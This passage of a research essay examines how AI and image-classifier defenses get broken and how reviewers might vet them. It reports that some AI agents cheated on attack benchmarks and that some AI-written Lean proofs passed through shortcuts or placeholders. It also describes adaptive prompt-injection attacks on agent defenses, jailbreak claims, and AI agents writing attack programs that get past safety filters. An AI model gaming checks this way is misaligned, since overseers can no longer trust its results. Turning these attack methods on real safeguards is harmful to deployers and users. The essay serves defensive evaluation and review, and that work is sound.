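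Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested such systems mostly on fixed lists of attacks, the kind of testing that had also made the twelve defenses of 2025 look strong. They therefore designed an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each action against a set of rules. Progent had reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The test was small, with a weak model and one handmade attack, and the team left stronger automated attacks for later work.

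*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested the program that searches a model's answers for secret values. This task is narrower, but the test was harder, and the program withstood an AI attacker that learned from its own failures over hundreds of rounds.

None of the theorems about prompts rules out these surviving defenses. But the defense trilemma also doesn't cover safety training or classifiers that judge prompts, and Nasr and colleagues defeated examples of both. So a defense isn't especially likely to survive just because the theorems don't cover it.

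### Gaps in the record

A break can match a theorem's prediction by coincidence. Seven of the nine defenses in the 2018 study failed because of misleading gradients, not geometry, and the attackers who got past four prompt filters in 2025 didn't use the cryptographic puzzles in the proof about such filters. These breaks came from ordinary design faults, so counting them as successes for the theorems would give the theorems too much credit.

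A theorem can also inspire the attack that seems to confirm it, as happened with Diffix and with the deployed chatbots. Guiding attackers to a real weakness is useful, but if they concentrate on defenses that a theorem covers, those defenses will appear to fail more often than others that nobody has tried to break.

The most serious gap is that abandoned defenses leave no record. Tramèr hopes that reductions will help researchers recognise unpromising directions and work on something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 teams consider building a new kind of detector, and a theorem persuades 15 of them not to. The other five publish, and attackers break all five. The published record shows five failures that any pessimist would have expected, but not the 15 projects that the theorem stopped. Stopping them may be the theorem's main benefit. If three of those projects would have worked,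 the record doesn't show that loss either.

The theorems had some effect on what designers build and claim. Differential privacy grew out of the reconstruction theorem, and the designers of some newer watermarks claim only that their schemes survive a limited number of edits. But the influence of theory is hard to separate from that of attacks, since anyone designing a watermark after March 2023 could also have learned from the success of paraphrasing attacks. Researchers could ask designers which ideas they dropped, and whether a proof or a failed experiment persuaded them.

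## Could reviewers reject defenses on theoretical grounds before publication?

Reviewers could reject a few defenses on theoretical grounds alone. More often, theory would only give them a reason to ask for better evidence. If they caught every false claim before anyone relied on it, the time-to-break would effectively be zero, because nobody would use a defense that later proved worthless.

People may start relying on a scheme long after its publication. HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard, had survived four years of public scrutiny and two rounds of expert review when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on it in July 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company's model developed the attack in about 60 hours, and CyberScoop reports that the attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. According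 to the newsletter qtonicquantum, HAWK was withdrawn 17 hours after the public disclosure, though its designers had known of the attack since June. No production system used HAWK, so the break harmed nobody. Machine learning defenses rarely go through such a trial period, which makes peer review more important.

### Four checks, from cheapest to most expensive

A reviewer could screen a defense in this order:

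1. Compare the reported numbers with simple bounds. For example, robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. This takes only the paper and a few minutes.
2. Translate the claim into a better-studied problem, as Tramèr's reduction does for detectors. The reviewer also needs up-to-date records for that problem.
3. Check whether an impossibility theorem covers the defense and its threat model.
4. Test the theorem's assumptions on the defense itself, which usually takes experiments.

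Reviewers can sometimes easily check whether a theorem covers a defense. *EVOMAL* (2026) studies coding agents that save programs for reuse. An attacker can submit a program that leads the agent to write a harmful one itself. The paper proves that a defense that inspects only what outsiders submit can't reduce this copying once it has let the attacker's program in. To apply the theorem, a reviewer only has to find out what the defense inspects. Testing the assumptions of the watermark theorem, by contrast, took seven editing tools, three watermarks and human judges.

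Reviewers can reject an evaluation if it reports a number that is impossible. If a defense's result translates into an implausible claim, they have reason to examine it more closely. A theorem refutes a defense's claim only if the theorem's assumptions hold for that defense.

### An invented defense

Suppose a paper presents Lantern, an imaginary detector that rejects suspicious CIFAR-10 images. Its designers report 94% accuracy on ordinary images. On attacked images, they report 90% robust accuracy with detection at ε = 8/255 and 85% at ε = 16/255, the largest value on their graph.

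These numbers don't violate any simple bound. They fall as the budget grows and stay below the ordinary accuracy. The grey-square argument doesn't apply, because a detector can reject a grey square.

The reviewer then applies the reduction and finds that the claim at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Tramèr compares the same hypothetical claim with 79%, the best result in 2022 without extra training data. That record is now old, so the other point on the graph is more useful. That point implies a classifier with 85% robust accuracy at 8/255, about ten percentage points above the best of the 98 models in Bunzel's comparison. The reviewer has good reason to doubt the claim but hasn't refuted it.

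The 2018 concentration theorems also limit detectors, through the reduction. But the concentration measured on CIFAR-10 would still allow a classifier to reach 93.7% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. Lantern's implied robust accuracy is lower, at 85%, so these theorems don't rule Lantern out.

The reviewer therefore asks the designers to extend the graph to ε = 1, where the true robust accuracy is 0% because an attacker can substitute a genuine picture of something else. Suppose the accuracy under the designers' attack is still 40%. The attack has then missed alterations that require no search, so nobody should trust its results at smaller budgets. The reviewer can recommend rejection without breaking Lantern at 8/255. If the new graph reaches 0%, the reviewer needs a different test of the attack.

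Meeting this request takes one more run of existing code. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues already tell designers to plot attack success against the attacker's budget and check that a larger budget helps the attacker. Conferences could go further and require at least one result at a budget where the correct result is known.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) defend this kind of rejection by comparing a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A referee can reject a proof because of an error without showing that the theorem is false. They argue that readers should likewise assume a defense doesn't work until a sound evaluation shows that it does.

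### Why theory has had little effect on reviewing

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted papers with impossible figures in 2023 and 2024. Carlini suspects that the reviewers were either unable to review the papers or too busy to do it properly. He says he knows little complexity theory and would ask for an expert if he had to review a claimed proof that P = NP. Reviewers of image defenses apparently didn't see a similar need. Correcting the record after acceptance was slow. Carlini spent six weeks asking Sabre's designers for details of their latest fix, and an appeal to the conference's program chairs made no difference.

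There is otherwise little evidence about how conferences treat theoretical arguments. A leading machine learning conference published Tramèr's reduction in 2022, but that is different from asking reviewers to use it. The 2019 guide mentions impossible numbers, but its list of severe flaws is mostly about threat models and adaptive attacks. Tramèr points out that guidelines and benchmarks are less developed for detectors than for classifiers. Even for classifiers, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers often test attacks on mismatched models, with unverified code and unequal computing budgets.

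Many theorems also rule out only perfect protection, so designers can avoid them by claiming less. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic continued to claim that nobody had found a "universal jailbreak" for its Claude Mythos model, and classified a jailbreak that had prompted a US government response as potentially "narrow". A proof that every model has some successful jailbreak doesn't contradict the claim about universal jailbreaks.

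A narrower claim can be an improvement because it tells users more precisely what to expect, and a universal jailbreak would still refute Anthropic's claim. Narrowing is a problem when designers do it only after someone breaks the defense. Reviewers can make this harder by insisting that the abstract state which attackers the defense is meant to stop.

### The cost of rejecting a useful defense

Reviewers who applied the concentration theorems to photographs would have rejected every paper on adversarial training. If other researchers had then abandoned adversarial training, nobody would have found out that the reviewers were wrong.

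Even a defense that often fails can be useful if it makes attacks unprofitable. Suppose each attempt to trick a shopping assistant costs a fraudster $1, and a success brings in $10. If half the attempts succeed, the fraudster makes $4 per attempt on average. A filter that cuts the success rate to 5% turns this into a loss of 50 cents, even if infinitely many prompts can get past it. But the filter barely hinders someone who needs only one success and is willing to pay the $20 it takes on average, such as someone looking for instructions to make a weapon. Reviewers should therefore ask how much a defense raises the cost of an attack, and for which attackers.

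That cost can fall after publication. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an AI coding agent wrote and improved programs that attack language models. On the paper's standard targets, the resulting attacks succeeded 17 percentage points more often than those from the strongest earlier automated method, and the agent's work cost $116 in model fees. A defense that only makes attacks expensive needs to be retested as attackers' tools improve.

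### Testing the attack

Zimmermann and colleagues developed a test of whether an attack is strong enough to support a claim of robustness. It plants a weakness in the defense and checks whether the designers' own attack finds it.

The test keeps most of the defended network and replaces its last layer. For each test picture, it generates many slightly altered copies well within the attacker's budget and at least one at the edge of the budget. It then trains the new last layer to label the copies at the edge differently from the rest. Once the layer does this without mistakes, each copy at the edge is an adversarial example within the attacker's reach. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the pictures. The attack should also do much better than random guessing; otherwise, the test was too easy.

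Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses, all of which had flawed evaluations. It detected the flaws in 11, including two defenses that nobody had yet broken. In one, by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack succeeded on only 4% of the pictures. The evaluation code had let part of the network change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and ran the attack longer, which cut robust accuracy from 60% to at most 1%. In the other, by Yang and colleagues, the designers' attack did not account for the detector. An attack that did reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

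The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the designers had aimed an otherwise valid attack at the wrong label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

The test also failed four of the 13 stronger attacks that did break these defenses. If we count those as false alarms, the true skill statistic is

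(11 × 9 − 4 × 2) / (13 × 13) = 0.54

compared with zero for a reviewer who distrusts every evaluation. This may be too harsh, because those four attacks probably could be improved. Still, a failed test is a reason to ask for a stronger attack, and it doesn't show that the defense itself is weak.

### Standard attacks

A simpler option is to run the same collection of attacks on every defense. Croce and Hein introduced one such collection, AutoAttack, in 2020. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that AutoAttack is still the standard tool behind RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. But the result can depend heavily on which attacks the collection includes. Zimmermann and colleagues measured one defense's robust accuracy at 32% with the original attack, 8% with an improved version and 0.7% with a third attack.

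Fixed attacks are even less informative for recent language models. In *AgentDyn* (2026), three standard kinds of prompt injection succeeded at most 5% of the time against GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A defense that did nothing would therefore appear to stop at least 95% of these attacks. The paper's handmade adaptive attacks succeeded at most 5.6% of the time.

*APEX* (2026) presents a defense for AI agents and reports that no adaptive attack succeeded on two benchmarks. Its designers also tried an automated attacker on another benchmark but left out the results because the attacker did little better than the original attacks. Nobody has shown that APEX fails, but either a weak attacker or a strong defense would produce such results. Testing whether the attacker finds a deliberately planted weakness could help distinguish the two.

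### AI agents as attackers

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code of published image defenses and asked for altered images that defeat the defenses. A combination of agents broke 37% of the real-world defenses and 87% of a set that experts had rewritten as clean exercises. Claude Opus 4 did only slightly better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises (79% against 75%), but it broke more than twice as many of the real-world defenses (30% against 13%). Much of the difficulty therefore came from handling messy research code, and models have become much better at programming since.

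The 37% figure is for models from mid-2025. The benchmark's public records, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, only go up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claudini* (2026) tested newer models as agents on the related task of writing general attack programs for use against language models. The best program by Claude Opus 4.6 got past a safety filter from OpenAI on 80% of harmful test requests, compared with 48% for the best of more than 30 existing methods. Programs by Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 also succeeded every time against a large model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection, while the best earlier method, after automatic tuning, had succeeded 82% of the time. The agents beat the existing methods mostly by recombining known ideas.

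Agents can also test other kinds of defenses. In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), agents found prompts that made an image generator draw birds again after the concept had supposedly been erased.

*Claudini* argues that every new defense should have to survive such agents. A conference that adopted this rule would need to check the agents' work, because some cheated. One exceeded the permitted length of the attack text and searched for lucky random settings, which improved its score in development but not on new test cases. For image defenses, a program can check whether each altered picture stays within the permitted amount of change and fools the classifier. The team must also attack a faithful version of the defense. Carlini and colleagues warn that a success on their benchmark doesn't prove that a defense is broken, because they may have simplified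 the defense or chosen poor settings.

The table compares these methods with the two theoretical checks that use only reported numbers. The results come from different samples, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Filter | What a reviewer needs | Results so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bounds | The paper | Exposed Sabre and AI-Guardian, but only after publication | Rarely apply at realistic budgets |
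| Tramèr's reduction | The paper and current records | Flagged 12 of 14 detectors, of which attackers had broken seven | Misses false claims below the record |
| Planted weaknesses | The code and the designers' attack | Caught 11 of 13 flawed evaluations | Misses some errors in how designers use an attack |
| Standard attacks | The code | Lowered 13 of more than 50 classifiers by over ten points | Don't adapt to the defense |
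| AI agents | The code and computing time | Broke 37% of real-world image defenses in 2025 | A failed attack proves little |

A reviewer doesn't need a theorem to reject a defense that an agent has already broken. Theory is more useful when designers haven't released code, or when the danger is future attacks on data that people can't take back.

### Reviews and proofs by AI

A conference could ask a language model to check every submission against known bounds, as GPT-4 did for the Sabre paper with Carlini's guidance. The check would cost little, and a human reviewer could quickly confirm any contradiction it found. More complex theoretical arguments are harder for AI reviewers to assess. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) cites a report by Juliet Meza on ways to tamper with Lean proofs. According to the report's title, AI reviewers "(Mostly)" miss the tampering.

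AI can also produce the theorems. In November 2026 Anthropic published four machine-checked papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to protect data from quantum computers. One gives a new quantum attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

The attack applies to lattices built from repeating blocks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains that for a fixed number of blocks, the number of steps grows roughly as

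n^(c × log n)

where n is the size of a block and c is a constant. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected, so the attack would eventually beat older ones as n increased. But Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that the US standards use fixed values of n between 256 and 1,024. At these sizes, the constant matters enormously. With base-2 logarithms and n = 256, the formula gives 2⁶⁴ steps if c is 1 and 2¹²⁸⁰ if c is 20. CIRG estimates that breaking even the weakest versions of two of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

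The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the standards are insecure. CIRG expects others to improve the attack, but it still advises organisations to keep adopting the new systems, because delay would leave them with older ones that a much smaller quantum computer could break. Rejecting the new systems over this theorem would therefore make people less safe.

CIRG also asks AI companies to report which systems resisted their attacks and how hard they tried to break them. Similar reports on machine learning defenses would help reviewers, who now hear mostly about the attacks that worked.

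### Do cheap proofs move the difficulty to the assumptions?

Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate "does not say that the statement means what you think it means". Richard DeMillo makes a similar point about the lattice papers in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) and links to Anthropic's list of departures in the formal versions.

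AI systems sometimes exploit this gap. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 proofs because the proofs used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. According to the post, nobody had yet run these tests systematically on the code that accompanied about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October.

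AI can also help with this checking. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used one AI agent to compare parts of Anthropic's proof with the original papers and another to challenge the first agent's findings. The final statement was the standard statement of the theorem. Many intermediate results differed from the published versions, but none of the differences he investigated revealed a mathematical error.

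A theorem about a defense has to describe real prompts, photographs or attackers accurately, whereas the work on a theorem about whole numbers is largely done once the formal statement is right. The defense trilemma has a complete Lean proof, but it is weakest in how well it describes real systems. Proofs that are easy to produce will therefore leave reviewers with more theorems whose assumptions still need testing. Designers could also use such proofs to make a weak defense look rigorous, by attaching a correct security proof that assumes an unrealistically weak attacker.

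If AI makes theorems easier to prove, their assumptions could also become easier to test. Reviewers now have to rely on existing theorems, many of which depend on quantities that are hard to measure, such as the mixing time of a random walk over texts. With AI, they could look for a theorem about the submitted defense that depends on something its designers can measure. For a database like Diffix, that would be the size of the errors in its answers.
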